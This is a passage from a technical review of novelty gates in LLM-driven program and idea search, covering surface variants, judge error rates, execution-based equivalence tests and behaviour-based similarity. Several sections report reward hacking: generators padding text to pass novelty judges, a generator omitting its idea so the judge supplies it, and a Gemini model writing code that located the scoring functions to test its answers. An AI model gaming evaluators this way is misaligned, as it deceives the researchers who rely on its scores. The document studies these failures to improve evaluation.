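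With 100 ideas and 20 attempts at each, the gate admits about 200 surface variants to the archive, whether its mistakes are independent across attempts or depend on the idea. If they are independent, the variants are spread over roughly 88 ideas. If they depend on the idea, 20 ideas have about ten variants each, which is worse for a generator that draws its examples at random.

Real judges probably fall somewhere between these cases. Given o4-mini's 18% rate of inconsistent answers, resubmitting an identical candidate would sometimes work but usually wouldn't. Rewording the candidate gives the judge new text to misread. Once a variant enters the archive, the next one must pass as new against two close matches instead of one. Telling the generator why a candidate was rejected may help it find wording that avoids the objection.

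### How often a generator repeats itself

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured how much a language model repeats itself without any selection among its proposals. They used a small programming language for steering an agent around a grid. A typical program turns the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves it forward. Its skeleton keeps only the structure: if some test succeeds, take some action; otherwise, take some action.

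Each chain began with one program. At each of 300 steps, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received the current program and the list of allowed commands and wrote a modified version, which replaced the current program if it was valid. Combining 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs gave 150 chains. For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains with a classical method that replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code.

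In 87% of the language-model chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of its steps returned to a skeleton that had already appeared. In 71% of the model's chains, it wrote fewer than 100 different programs. The classical method visited about 143 skeletons and 270 programs per chain, so the language the programs were written in allowed much more variety than the model usually produced.

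Exact repeats pose little threat to an archive because any gate can catch them by comparing texts. The programs that matter here differ in text but reuse a skeleton. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the instructions, a typical one and the extremes, 30 times each, and we can estimate the share of such programs from their averages.

| Instruction asked for | Different programs | Different skeletons | Programs reusing a skeleton |
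|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 | 48% |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 | 88% |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 | 64% |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 | 97% |
| Classical method, no instruction | 270 | 143 | 47% |

If every reuse of a skeleton were a surface variant, f would be about 0.9 for the typical instruction, even after exact copies were removed. The true f could be higher or lower than these percentages because the study looked only at structure. An agent that turns left at walls has the same skeleton as one that turns right, but they take different routes through a maze. Programs with different skeletons can also do the same thing, such as one that moves forward and one that first tests for a wall but moves forward whatever the result.

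The setup also lacked the novelty judge and archive that a real search has. The model saw only the latest program, so it couldn't check whether it had written the next one before. In one chain it spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs. A search that shows the model several archived examples and rejects repeats might escape such loops. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selecting for good scores might also help, but they leave that question open.

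A high f isn't inevitable, either. Seven models received the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. Both Gemini and GPT-5 Mini produced more varied programs with reasoning on. Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so the ranking is rough, but the range is far too wide to assume one value of f for language models in general.

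The wording of the instruction was hard to choose by intuition because prompts that looked alike could give very different results. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running such chains before a search to find an instruction that keeps producing new forms. This takes little compute and lowers f without changing the judge.

### An archive that grows while its diversity stays flat

*QD-Rec* describes a complete search in which a GPT-5.6 language model decides which candidates enter the archive by comparing each one with its three nearest neighbours. Each candidate is an item from a fixed list, such as a company that Disney might buy, with a written reason for choosing it. Over runs of 1,000 evaluations, the archive kept growing, but its diversity (again 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of entries) changed little after about the first 100 evaluations.

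According to the paper, the archive can grow without raising the average distance because a language model decides what enters it, and no embedding threshold applies to that verdict. The archive can therefore accept distinct reasons that lie within the region it already covers. A sceptic would say instead that the later entries are surface variants that the judge wrongly accepted as new.

Average diversity can't show whether an archive is filling with copies, because an average over all pairs hardly reacts to them. If a search starts with 100 entries that are all equally far apart and adds an exact copy of each, the archive has 19,900 pairs, of which only 100 consist of an entry and its copy. Average diversity falls by just 0.5%, although half the archive adds nothing new. If the 100 additions had been new and just as far from everything else, average diversity wouldn't have changed, so the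 two archives would look the same on a graph.

Other details favour the paper's reading. No final QD-Rec archive contained the same item twice, so each entry at least concerns a different company, customer, paper or book. That is mostly because the step that picks items gives a bonus to those unlike the ones already in the archive, so the lack of repeats isn't evidence that the judge is accurate. The embeddings may also miss real differences between reasons, because they cover the item's description as well as the reason. A customer's description averages 685 words, so two quite different arguments for selling to similar customers could have similar embeddings.

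Whether a repeated reason matters depends on what the user wants. If the archive recommends ten small studios to Disney, each because it owns popular children's characters, all ten are useful to someone listing companies to call, but they give only one strategy to someone who wants several. The paper's stated motive for including company takeovers is to get a diverse set of strategies.

The judge did not admit everything. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the reasons, the final archives ranged from an average of 82 entries, for customers who might buy an online course, to 789, for papers that might interest a researcher at a start-up. A judge that admitted only 82 entries in 1,000 evaluations was not very lenient, but many of those entries could still be repeats. If 97% of proposals were variants, a false-novel rate of 7% would account for 68 of the 82.

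### More diversity without better results

If surface variants were holding a search back, a gate that kept them out should improve its results. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, gates generally raised measured diversity but didn't consistently raise the best score. For example, the two didn't rise together on the job-scheduling task, where a program has to finish work on rented computers before a deadline at the lowest cost. This result is based on averages over 12 versions of the search loop with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

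| Gate | Diversity | Lowest cost found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | $91.94 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 0.05 | $93.93 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | 0.05 | $95.79 |
| Threshold of 0.95 and language model | 0.03 | $95.93 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 0.13 | $91.68 |
| Threshold of 0.8 and language model | 0.03 | $94.82 |

The strict threshold made the candidates about six times as diverse. It also saved 26 cents, but this is much less than the uncertainty on each cost, which is around three dollars.

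Adding the language-model judge to the strict threshold brought diversity back down to 0.03. The judge evidently accepted enough candidates that the threshold alone would have rejected to keep the population uniform. Diversity also fell with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the generator, from 0.18 with the threshold alone to 0.07 with the judge. There was no such drop on a task about moving data between cloud providers. The extra programs the judge accepted weren't necessarily surface variants, since the scheduling programs all have similar embeddings and the judge's prompt counts a changed setting as a real difference.

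The extra diversity may have helped so little for one of two reasons. The gates may have encouraged programs that were written differently but worked the same way, so the search explored no more than before. Or the programs may really have differed, but a lack of variety wasn't limiting the search.

The paper has good evidence that something other than lost diversity was holding the searches back. Runs whose first 15 candidates had a better median score tended to end with better results. On the cloud-data task, the best third of the runs started out slightly more varied than the rest, but they also lost their diversity as they narrowed onto a good solution.

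This correlation could arise because some versions of the loop are better throughout, so the researchers also intervened on the starting program. They spent part of the budget on parallel attempts, took the single best program and started three published systems from it, including ShinkaEvolve. With the same total budget, final scores rose by 2% to 21% on all five tasks. One good starting program adds almost no diversity, so the quality of the starting program was a bottleneck in these searches.

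Nobody compared how the programs behaved, so we don't know whether the extra diversity was real or whether the gates also encouraged superficial differences. A gate that compares behaviour would test this more directly, and Zhang and Lu have run searches with one. The five tasks also reward a single best answer, whereas a collection of training tasks or research ideas is worth less if its entries repeat each other, even when its best entry is excellent.

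These search loops could also accept undisguised repeats. They kept only 15 candidates, dropping the worst when a new one arrived, and the gate compared each proposal only with those 15. A program that had already failed and been dropped could therefore be proposed again word for word and pass as new.

### Selection and training

In the searches so far, variants that the judge misses enter the archive and may influence later proposals as examples, but the generator's parameters never change. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward includes novelty, the generator learns to produce whatever gets a high novelty score.

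Suppose a generator disguises nine in ten of its variants with new names, and 2% of these pass the gate. It pads the other tenth with a page of background, and 30% of these pass. The overall false-novel rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 4.8%. Even before any training, padded variants make up 10% of the variants proposed but 62.5% of those admitted to the archive. If training on the judge's verdicts then leads the generator to pad nine variants in ten, the false-novel rate rises to 27.2% even though the judge hasn't changed, so a rate measured before training would no longer apply.

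The clearest experiment on this concerns mathematics questions. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, studied an earlier system called R-Zero, in which one copy of a language model writes questions and another learns by answering them. The writer's reward for a question is:

reward = min(s, 1 − s) − λ · (size of the question's group / size of the batch)

Here s is the share of the solver's attempts that agree on the most common answer, and the first part is highest when s is about one half. The second part is a penalty for repetition, weighted by λ. The system groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases. If 20 of 100 questions fall into one group, each gets a penalty of 0.2λ.

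A writer can avoid the penalty by changing the story. The writer could first ask how many rabbits are on a farm where the chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs in total. The next question could be how many cars are in a car park with 10 vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, that have 28 wheels in total. The questions share few words, but both require the same two equations, and both answers are four.

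As training went on, the penalty fell, which suggested more variety, but the underlying solutions repeated more often, both within each round and between rounds. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare new questions with their three nearest predecessors, and the share it classified as equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. For the smaller of two models, the solver's average on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and dropped to 42.9 after five, almost back to where it had started.

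Some of this repetition is unrelated to wording, because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch and the writer could reuse the previous round's questions without penalty. The rise from 71% to 84% measures those repeats across rounds. The increase within rounds is better evidence that the word-based penalty failed, but the writer still may not have learned to disguise repeats. The reward for difficulty could have led it to produce a few types of question, which it happened to phrase in different ways.

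Li and colleagues changed both parts of the penalty. They used another model to translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then compared embeddings of the programs, which should be nearly identical for the farm and car park questions. They also compared each question with a memory of earlier rounds. The share of questions that GPT-4o judged to be repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the solver kept improving for five rounds, reaching a score of 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the program comparison, so checking against earlier rounds mattered at least as much as detecting reworded questions.

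GPT-4o still classified more than half the questions as repeats, and its error rate on such questions is unknown. The improved benchmark scores are stronger evidence because they don't depend on any measure of similarity. Rewarding different wording can also produce more than surface changes. In EVE, Heng and colleagues rewarded a model for programs with little BLEU overlap, and the pictures the programs produced became more varied too.

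Rewards for research ideas are easier to game. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes training that gives an idea one reward for correct format and another for novelty. To judge novelty, the system finds related papers and averages the idea's cosine similarity to them. It converts that average into a score from 0 to 10, where lower similarity means a higher score, and gives the reward if the score is above 5.

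Averaging similarity can make a copy look more novel than an original idea. Suppose the system retrieves ten papers, and an idea copies one exactly (similarity 1) but has a similarity of only 0.3 to each of the others. Its average is 0.37, while an original idea with a similarity of 0.5 to all ten averages 0.5. Li and colleagues guard against this by penalising the highest similarity as well as the average. The reward also has no term for whether an idea makes sense, so a generator could increase it by producing ideas unrelated to the literature.

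Using a language model as the judge creates other loopholes. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training an idea generator against such a judge, whose prompt went through more than fifty versions. By reading outputs during training, the researchers found many forms of reward hacking, meaning ways to get a high reward without doing the task. In one, the generator left out the actual idea, and the judge filled it in while reasoning about the proposal, then gave credit for it. This differs from a reworded repeat because the proposal contains no idea. The researchers responded by refining the prompt and having several models deliberate over each verdict.

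*DeepInnovator* (2026) tries to prevent such tricks. One model comments on an idea and suggests improvements, and a separate model sets the reward, so the generator can't gain anything by echoing the comments. The paper argues that this also stops the generator from padding its text or inserting impressive keywords, but if the reward model happens to favour padding, the generator can discover this by trial and error, even without comments.

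Training isn't always necessary for this kind of exploitation. During the cloud-data searches in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose parameters were fixed throughout, wrote a program that looked for the functions used to score it so it could test answers on them and keep the best. The researchers found this by inspecting the programs by hand. Such programs typically scored above 0.015, while legitimate ones reached about 0.01, so the researchers then discarded every result above 0.015. A score filter like this would not catch a program that exploits a novelty judge, because that program gets the same "novel" verdict as everything else in the archive.

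## Testing programs by running them

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change its output, so a test that runs the program won't count the renamed copy as new. The simplest tests compare only final results. Others also measure the time and memory a program uses, or record its steps towards a solution.

### Grouping programs by their scores

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs to solve mathematical problems. FunSearch runs each new program on a fixed set of inputs and scores it on each one. The list of scores is the program's signature, and the system puts programs with the same signature into one cluster.

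One of its problems is to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. A rule called first fit uses the first bin with enough room, while best fit uses the bin where the item leaves the least space. Suppose each bin holds 10 and the items are 5, 6 and 4. Both rules put the 5 and the 6 in separate bins. First fit then puts the 4 with the 5, and best fit puts it with the 6, so both use two bins. If a second 5 arrives, best fit can put it with the first 5, but first fit needs a third bin.

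On these two lists, first fit has the signature (2, 3) and best fit has (2, 2). A renamed copy of best fit also gets (2, 2) and joins its cluster. With only the shorter list, first fit and best fit would have shared a cluster even though they packed the items differently, because a signature contains only scores, not full outputs.

FunSearch keeps the copies but limits their influence. To choose an example for the language model, it first picks a cluster, favouring those with high scores, and then picks a program from that cluster, favouring short ones. Suppose there are ten clusters with equal scores, one containing 50 copies of a program and the others one program each. A random choice among all 59 entries would pick one of the copies 85% of the time, but FunSearch picks their cluster only 10% of the time. Because it favours short programs, it is also less likely to choose a copy padded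 with unused code.

### What matching results can prove

Two programs can agree on every input tested and still differ on an untested one. For example, one might return n² for every whole number n, and the other might do the same except at n = 1,000,003, where it returns 0. Sohail and Ali (2025) point out in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* that checking every input shows whether two programs always agree, if the task allows only a finite set of inputs and both programs always finish. Most tasks allow too many inputs for this.

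Reading the code can't always fill the gap either. For any program P, we can write a program Q that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Q is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. Proofs for particular pairs are still possible.

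A single differing output, by contrast, proves that two programs differ, provided the input is valid and each program always gives the same output for it. If P finishes after 500 steps, running Q with n = 500 gives 1, which distinguishes Q from the program that always returns 0. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a counterexample and agreement on a sample. If a gate judges programs only by their results, testing too few inputs therefore leads to false-duplicate verdicts.

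### Checking a model's verdict by execution

EquiBench found that some models call many restructured programs inequivalent. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *HyClone*, use execution to correct such mistakes:

1. A language model reads two programs and decides whether they are equivalent. If it answers yes, the system accepts the verdict.
2. If it answers no, the model writes a set of test inputs for each program. The system discards inputs that make the program crash and asks for more if necessary.
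3. The system runs both programs on both sets.
4. If the outputs match on at least 80% of each set, the system changes the verdict to equivalent.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 751 pairs of Python functions, using 16 inputs for each function.

| Model | Equivalent pairs recognised, model alone | With execution | Inequivalent pairs called equivalent, model alone | With execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
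| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 81% | 1% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 85% | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 85% | 13% | 20% |

As a novelty gate, HyClone would cut GPT-4o-mini's false-novel rate from 94% to 19% but raise its false-duplicate rate from 1% to 17%. Execution can't correct a wrong "equivalent" verdict because HyClone never runs those pairs. With each model, about half the pairs HyClone called equivalent were inequivalent, partly because the dataset contains many more inequivalent pairs than equivalent ones.

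The 80% rule probably contributes to these errors. With 16 inputs in each set, two programs can disagree on three and still count as equivalent, although one valid disagreement would prove that they differ. Discarding crashes can hide differences too, for example when one function crashes on an empty list and the other returns zero.

Testing programs on more inputs removed some errors but added others. With GPT-4o-mini, going from 1 input per program to 50 reduced the number of inequivalent pairs judged equivalent from 190 to 102. But the share of equivalent pairs recognised also fell, from 90% to 74%. Equivalent programs should agree on every valid input, so the model may have written some inputs that the functions weren't meant to handle.

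Running programs does have the advantage that questioning a result doesn't change it. When Liang and colleagues questioned DeepSeek-V3's verdicts within the same conversation, the model changed 76% of them and its accuracy fell from 84% to 16%.

Results from running programs can also improve the retrieval step. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes FuzzTuning, which adds examples of a program's inputs and outputs to its code when adapting a model that searches for programs with the same function. On a scale where 100 is perfect, this raised one model's retrieval score from 84.3 to 92.0 and another's from 90.5 to 93.4. A gate using such a model might be less likely to omit the original of a rewritten program from the reference pool.

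### Finding inputs that separate programs

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes QD-LLM, a search that builds archives of varied programs and texts. The paper includes four archived programs that find the elements two lists share. One turns the lists into sets, one uses recursion, one filters the first list, and one counts how often each element occurs. The table shows what each program returns for three pairs of lists.

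| Program | [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [1, 1] and [1] | [1, 1] and [1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | [2, 3] | [1] | [1] |
| Recursion | [2, 3] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Filter | [2, 3] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Counting | [2, 3] | [1] | [1, 1] |

All four programs give the same output on the first pair of lists, but their outputs on the other two pairs separate them into three groups. The recursive and filtering programs agree on any ordinary short lists, but with Python's default settings the recursive one crashes if the first list has a few thousand elements.

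QD-LLM divides its archive into cells by text embeddings, length, complexity and coding style, not by these outputs, and keeps the best program in each cell. The recursive and filtering programs therefore occupy different cells, although someone interested only in results would usually count them as the same program.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the programs in their archives behaved in usefully different ways. For 50 functions outside their main benchmark, they counted the kinds of edge case that the programs exercised, such as empty inputs, negative numbers and very large inputs. QD-LLM's programs covered an average of 4.2 kinds per function, compared with 3.1 for the earlier method from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, so some of the variety seems to affect behaviour. But QD-LLM had filled 46% more cells on the main benchmark, so its archives may have covered more edge cases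 only because they contained more programs.

In a second comparison, a smaller model trained on 500 of QD-LLM's solutions solved 68.2% of new problems, while one trained on 500 solutions from the other method solved 63.0%. Variety in coding style might explain the difference, even if many of the programs gave the same results.

A language model can also look for inputs on which two particular programs produce different outputs. *BACE* (2026), a system that develops programs and tests together, does this when two programs behave identically on every current test. It gives the model both programs and the tests they both pass, and the model writes a script that generates new inputs likely to expose a difference. The system then runs both programs on these inputs and keeps any that produce different outputs. A novelty gate could do the same before it rejects a candidate as a repeat.

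A program's behaviour on the inputs used for scoring can also be a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve. They rescored the best programs from runs on programming-contest problems, using private tests that the searches had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, improving on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points, a drop that a signature made from the public tests would not have shown.

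### Measuring how far outputs differ

A signature shows whether programs match, but not how far apart they are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, use a functional distance for this. For bin packing, they give each program the same K test situations, each with an item and several partly filled bins. The program assigns every bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest. If sₖ and tₖ are the lists of priorities that two programs produce in situation k, their distance is:

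D = 1 − (1/K) · [cos(s₁, t₁) + cos(s₂, t₂) + … + cos(s_K, t_K)]

The novelty of a program is its distance to the nearest earlier one. Renaming variables doesn't affect this distance, but other changes can affect it without changing how the program packs bins. Suppose one program gives two bins the priorities (2, 1), and a second adds 10 to both, giving (12, 11). Both programs choose the first bin, yet the distance between them is 0.04. A third program, with priorities (11, 12), chooses the second bin, but its distance from the second program is only 0.004. Adding a constant therefore counts as a change ten times as large as choosing a different bin.

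Comparing the chosen bins would avoid this error but hide the difference between near-ties and strong preferences. For equations, the study again averages the cosine between outputs. Taken literally, this is very crude for single-number outputs, because the cosine shows only whether the two numbers have the same sign.

### Memory, operations and running time

Insertion sort and merge sort return the same list, so no comparison of results can separate them. Sohail and Ali's EMOC, short for Evaluation-Memory-Operations-Complexity, adds three measurements to the outputs:

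- Evaluation is 1 if two programs disagree on any tested input, and 0 otherwise.
- Memory records how much memory use grows from each input size to the next.
- Operations counts the basic operations in each program, such as additions and multiplications.
- Complexity records how much the running time grows from each input size to the next.

When a randomly ordered list doubles from 1,000 numbers to 2,000, insertion sort takes about four times as long and merge sort about 2.2 times as long. If programs are scored on this growth instead of total time, a program that is always twice as slow as another gets the same score.

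Sohail and Ali collected 350 Python programs for sorting lists, searching lists and testing for prime numbers. They used EMOC to cluster the sorting programs without using their labels, and the clusters matched the known algorithms for 79.1% of those programs. However, they gave the clustering method the number of kinds of algorithm in advance, which wouldn't be known for an archive of new programs.

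Sohail and Ali also had GPT-4o write sorting programs with increasing amounts of randomness. They found that more randomness led the programs to use a wider range of operations but did not produce a wide variety of algorithms. All the working programs sorted correctly, so their outputs alone would have shown no variety.

The extra measurements make padding a problem again. Sohail and Ali give the example of a program that tests whether a² + b² = c². A second version also calculates the sum of the factorials of a and b but never uses it. Both versions always return the same answer, but the second takes more memory, time and operations, so EMOC can treat them as different. Sohail and Ali suggest removing unused calculations before comparing programs.

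### Comparing the steps towards a solution

Zhang and Lu's method, BehaveSim, compares two programs by their trajectories, the ordered sequences of intermediate solutions they produce. For a program solving the travelling salesman problem, these solutions are the partial routes after each new city. For a program searching for the lowest point of a curve, they are the points it tries.

It first needs a distance between individual solutions. For routes and other ordered lists, it uses the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the largest possible number. For numerical solutions, it uses ordinary straight-line distance, again divided by the largest distance possible. It then compares two trajectories X and Y by dynamic time warping, which matches their solutions in order and allows one trajectory to pause while the other catches up:

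DTW(X, Y) = the smallest possible sum of d(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all matched pairs

A valid matching starts with both first solutions, ends with both last ones, and never goes backwards. The similarity of the trajectories is:

Sim(X, Y) = 1 − DTW(X, Y) / (length of the shorter trajectory)

Suppose two programs search for the lowest point on a line from 0 to 10. The first tries 0, 4 and 8, and the second tries 0, 2, 4 and 8. The distance between two points is the gap between them divided by 10. Each cell in the table below contains the distance between its two points plus the smallest total among the cells to its left, above it, and diagonally above and to the left.

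| First program ↓ / second program → | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The bottom-right cell gives the total distance, 0.2, which comes entirely from the extra stop at 2. The shorter trajectory has three points, so the similarity is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93. A third program that tries 0, 10 and 8 has a total distance of 0.6 from the first and a similarity of 0.80. All three programs end at 8, so comparing only their final results would treat them as the same.

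One problem and one starting point may not be typical. BehaveSim therefore takes the average over problem instances I and starting points s, written here as E:

BehaveSim(A, B) = E over I [ E over s [ Sim(trajectory of A, trajectory of B) ] ]

Both programs run on the same instance from the same start each time. If they score 0.93 from one start and 0.85 from another, the average score is 0.89.

### BehaveSim on the known pairs

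Zhang and Lu applied BehaveSim to the 30 program pairs on which embeddings had rated rewritten copies as less similar than programs that only looked alike. They also compared the programs by their final results and by their full execution traces, which record how a program's variables change as it runs. The table shows the average similarity.

| Pair | Final results | Full trace, compared by Jina embeddings | BehaveSim |
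|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text, same results, different steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar text, different results and steps | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Different text, same results and steps | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Different text, same results, different steps | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

All six rewritten copies scored 1.00, and none of the other 24 pairs scored above 0.90. For someone collecting algorithms, a threshold of 0.95 would therefore classify every pair correctly. The full trace did much worse despite recording more. Zhang and Lu suggest that changes in variables unrelated to solving the problem obscure the useful information.

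The perfect separation partly reflects the benchmark's design, which defines the groups by the same kind of steps that BehaveSim measures. Some of BehaveSim's low scores are also debatable. Two matrix multiplications that differ only in loop order, which many programmers would call the same algorithm, scored 0.32, lower than 13 of the 14 pairs of different sorting algorithms. Two pairs of bin-packing programs with slightly different settings scored 0.90 and 0.59, so a small change in a setting can have a small or large effect on the score.

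BehaveSim only works for iterative algorithms, which improve or extend a solution step by step, because a formula that gives its answer at once has no trajectory to compare. Someone must also decide what counts as an intermediate solution and how to measure the distance between two of them, much as designers of earlier novelty searches had to choose how to describe behaviour.

The choice of trajectory distance sometimes affects the result. Zhang and Lu compared eight optimisation methods using four distances. Dynamic time warping largely agreed with two of the others, but under a measure based on the direction of each step, a different method was sometimes the most similar.

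### Does variety in behaviour improve a search?

The gates in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* increased the variety of embeddings but did not reliably improve results, perhaps because the programs differed only on the surface. Zhang and Lu instead encouraged variety in program behaviour in two search systems.

FunSearch divides its programs among islands, as ShinkaEvolve does, and normally puts a new program on its parents' island. Zhang and Lu's version puts it on the island whose programs behave most like it. They also modified EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), which improves rules for solving optimisation problems, by adding a second goal of finding programs that behave differently from the best one so far. Neither change rejects repeated programs outright.

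Both systems were tested with GPT-5 Nano on three problems: building a large set of vectors under certain restrictions, the travelling salesman problem, and circle packing. The table gives the best result, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| System | Vector set: gap to best known | Travelling salesman: gap to best known | Circle packing: sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
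| FunSearch | 5.84% ± 0.55 | 25.22% ± 0.56 | 2.6259 ± 0.0051 |
| FunSearch with BehaveSim | 5.24% ± 1.05 | 17.37% ± 0.23 | 2.6293 ± 0.0026 |
| EoH | 5.99% ± 0.20 | 18.86% ± 0.20 | 2.5724 ± 0.0482 |
| EoH with BehaveSim | 5.33% ± 0.85 | 16.55% ± 2.80 | 2.6263 ± 0.0054 |

All six averages improved, but most of the differences are uncertain because each average comes from only three runs. The clearest gain is FunSearch's on the travelling salesman problem, where the gap shrank by almost eight percentage points and results varied little between runs.

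Better grouping may not account for all of that gain, because Zhang and Lu's version of FunSearch can also draw its two example programs from different islands. On the vector problem, results improved as it did this more often, and got worse without the initial grouping by behaviour. The comparison was also with the original systems, so it doesn't show whether grouping programs by their embeddings would have helped as much.

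Zhang and colleagues ran the same search with 15 models on eight tasks, including bin packing, equations, route planning and prompt writing, and produced about 72,000 candidates. They found no general benefit from novelty. Neither a run's average novelty nor its novelty at the start predicted the final result. The best predictor was how often a run found a new best solution, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. This relationship is partly built in, since a run that keeps finding new best solutions is likely to finish well.

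Most of these novelty scores used outputs or the solutions themselves, so different wording alone can't explain the result. Errors in the functional distance could still have hidden a benefit in some tasks. But the study also found that novelty raised the chance of a new best solution when the candidates stayed close together, and raised it much less when they were scattered.

This may help explain the improvement in FunSearch. With BehaveSim, programs on the same island behaved more alike than before, while those on different islands behaved less alike. Each island could refine one approach without the whole search settling on it. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and the two studies used different models and search methods.

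### Irrelevant changes and noise

Two outputs can differ in ways that don't matter. For the lists [3, 1] and [1, 3], the filtering program above returns [3, 1], while the version with sets returns [1, 3]. If the user only wants to know which elements the lists share, the order is irrelevant, so the gate should sort both outputs before comparing them.

Rounding causes similar problems. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A small tolerance would treat these answers as equal, but a loose comparison can hide real errors. For example, HyClone compares numerical outputs by cosine similarity, which ignores scale, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) would match perfectly.

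No tolerance for differences in output can establish whether a changed setting matters. Pelleriti and colleagues found that changing numerical settings was the most common edit in their searches. Many such edits alter the output on at least one input, so an exact comparison would count the edited programs as new.

A program that uses random numbers can give different results each time it runs, as when a circle-packing program starts from a random arrangement. A gate can fix the random seed so that both runs start alike, but an edit that uses one extra random number then shifts all the later ones, so a harmless change can look important. Zhang and Lu's alternative is to run each program several times and compare the range of solutions at each step, which is more reliable but takes longer. Comparing unchanged programs with themselves would show how often randomness alone leads a gate to wrongly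 judge a program novel.

Measured running times are noisy because other work on the computer can slow a program down. They also depend on the input. Insertion sort is fast on a list already in order and slow on one in reverse order, and a random sample of inputs may miss both extremes. Sohail and Ali therefore include known best and worst cases in their inputs.

### The cost of looking more closely

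FunSearch needs no extra computation to get its signatures because it has to score every program anyway. But scoring a program can take minutes on many problems, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used 150 evaluators to keep up with 15 copies of the language model. A gate could reduce the computation by trying each candidate on a few small inputs first.

Comparing trajectories adds work for every program in the archive. In Zhang and Lu's travelling salesman task, each program builds routes through 50 cities on five maps. Comparing two programs step by step requires calculating 50 × 50 distances on each map, or 12,500 across all five. Comparing one candidate with an archive of 1,000 programs would require 12.5 million distances.

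Recording only some of the steps saves time but can hide differences. When Zhang and Lu left out the last 30% of each trajectory, the scores barely changed, but when they left out half, the average score for programs with different text and different steps rose from 0.46 to 0.64. The rewritten copies stayed at 1.00 in every version.

Comparing outputs first also helps. If two deterministic programs give different results on the same input, they can't have taken exactly the same steps, so a gate that checks for exact repeats needs to compare trajectories only when the results match. Signatures are small enough that a search can keep them even for programs it has dropped, which would let it recognise a failed program if the generator proposes it again. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during their searches were exact copies of lines deleted earlier, although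 the programs containing them could still be new.

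## Testing tasks by the agents that attempt them

Unlike a program, a training task has no output to test until an agent attempts it. If "gather wood" is "collect wood" under another name, agents should do equally well on both. A new task should change which agents do best, or require agents that have mastered the old task to learn something more. These tests don't rely on a language model's reading of the task, so they could expose repeats that a novelty judge has missed.

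### Comparing how tasks rank agents

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a walker on each. The system measures a course's novelty by comparing its settings, such as stump height and gap width, with those of earlier courses.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced the settings with the walkers' own results. Their measure is called PATA-EC, short for Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization. They give the example of a walker that keeps one leg raised. It wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it can step over stumps, so it comes first on a course full of them. The measure takes five steps:

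1. Run every current and archived agent on the task and record the scores.
2. Clip the scores to a fixed range, so that differences between two outright failures, or between two agents that have both mastered the task, don't count.
3. Replace the scores with ranks.
4. Rescale the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
5. Compute the straight-line distance between this list of ranks and the list for each earlier task. The novelty of the task is its average distance to the five nearest.

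For two tasks with rescaled ranks a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, the distance is:

d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

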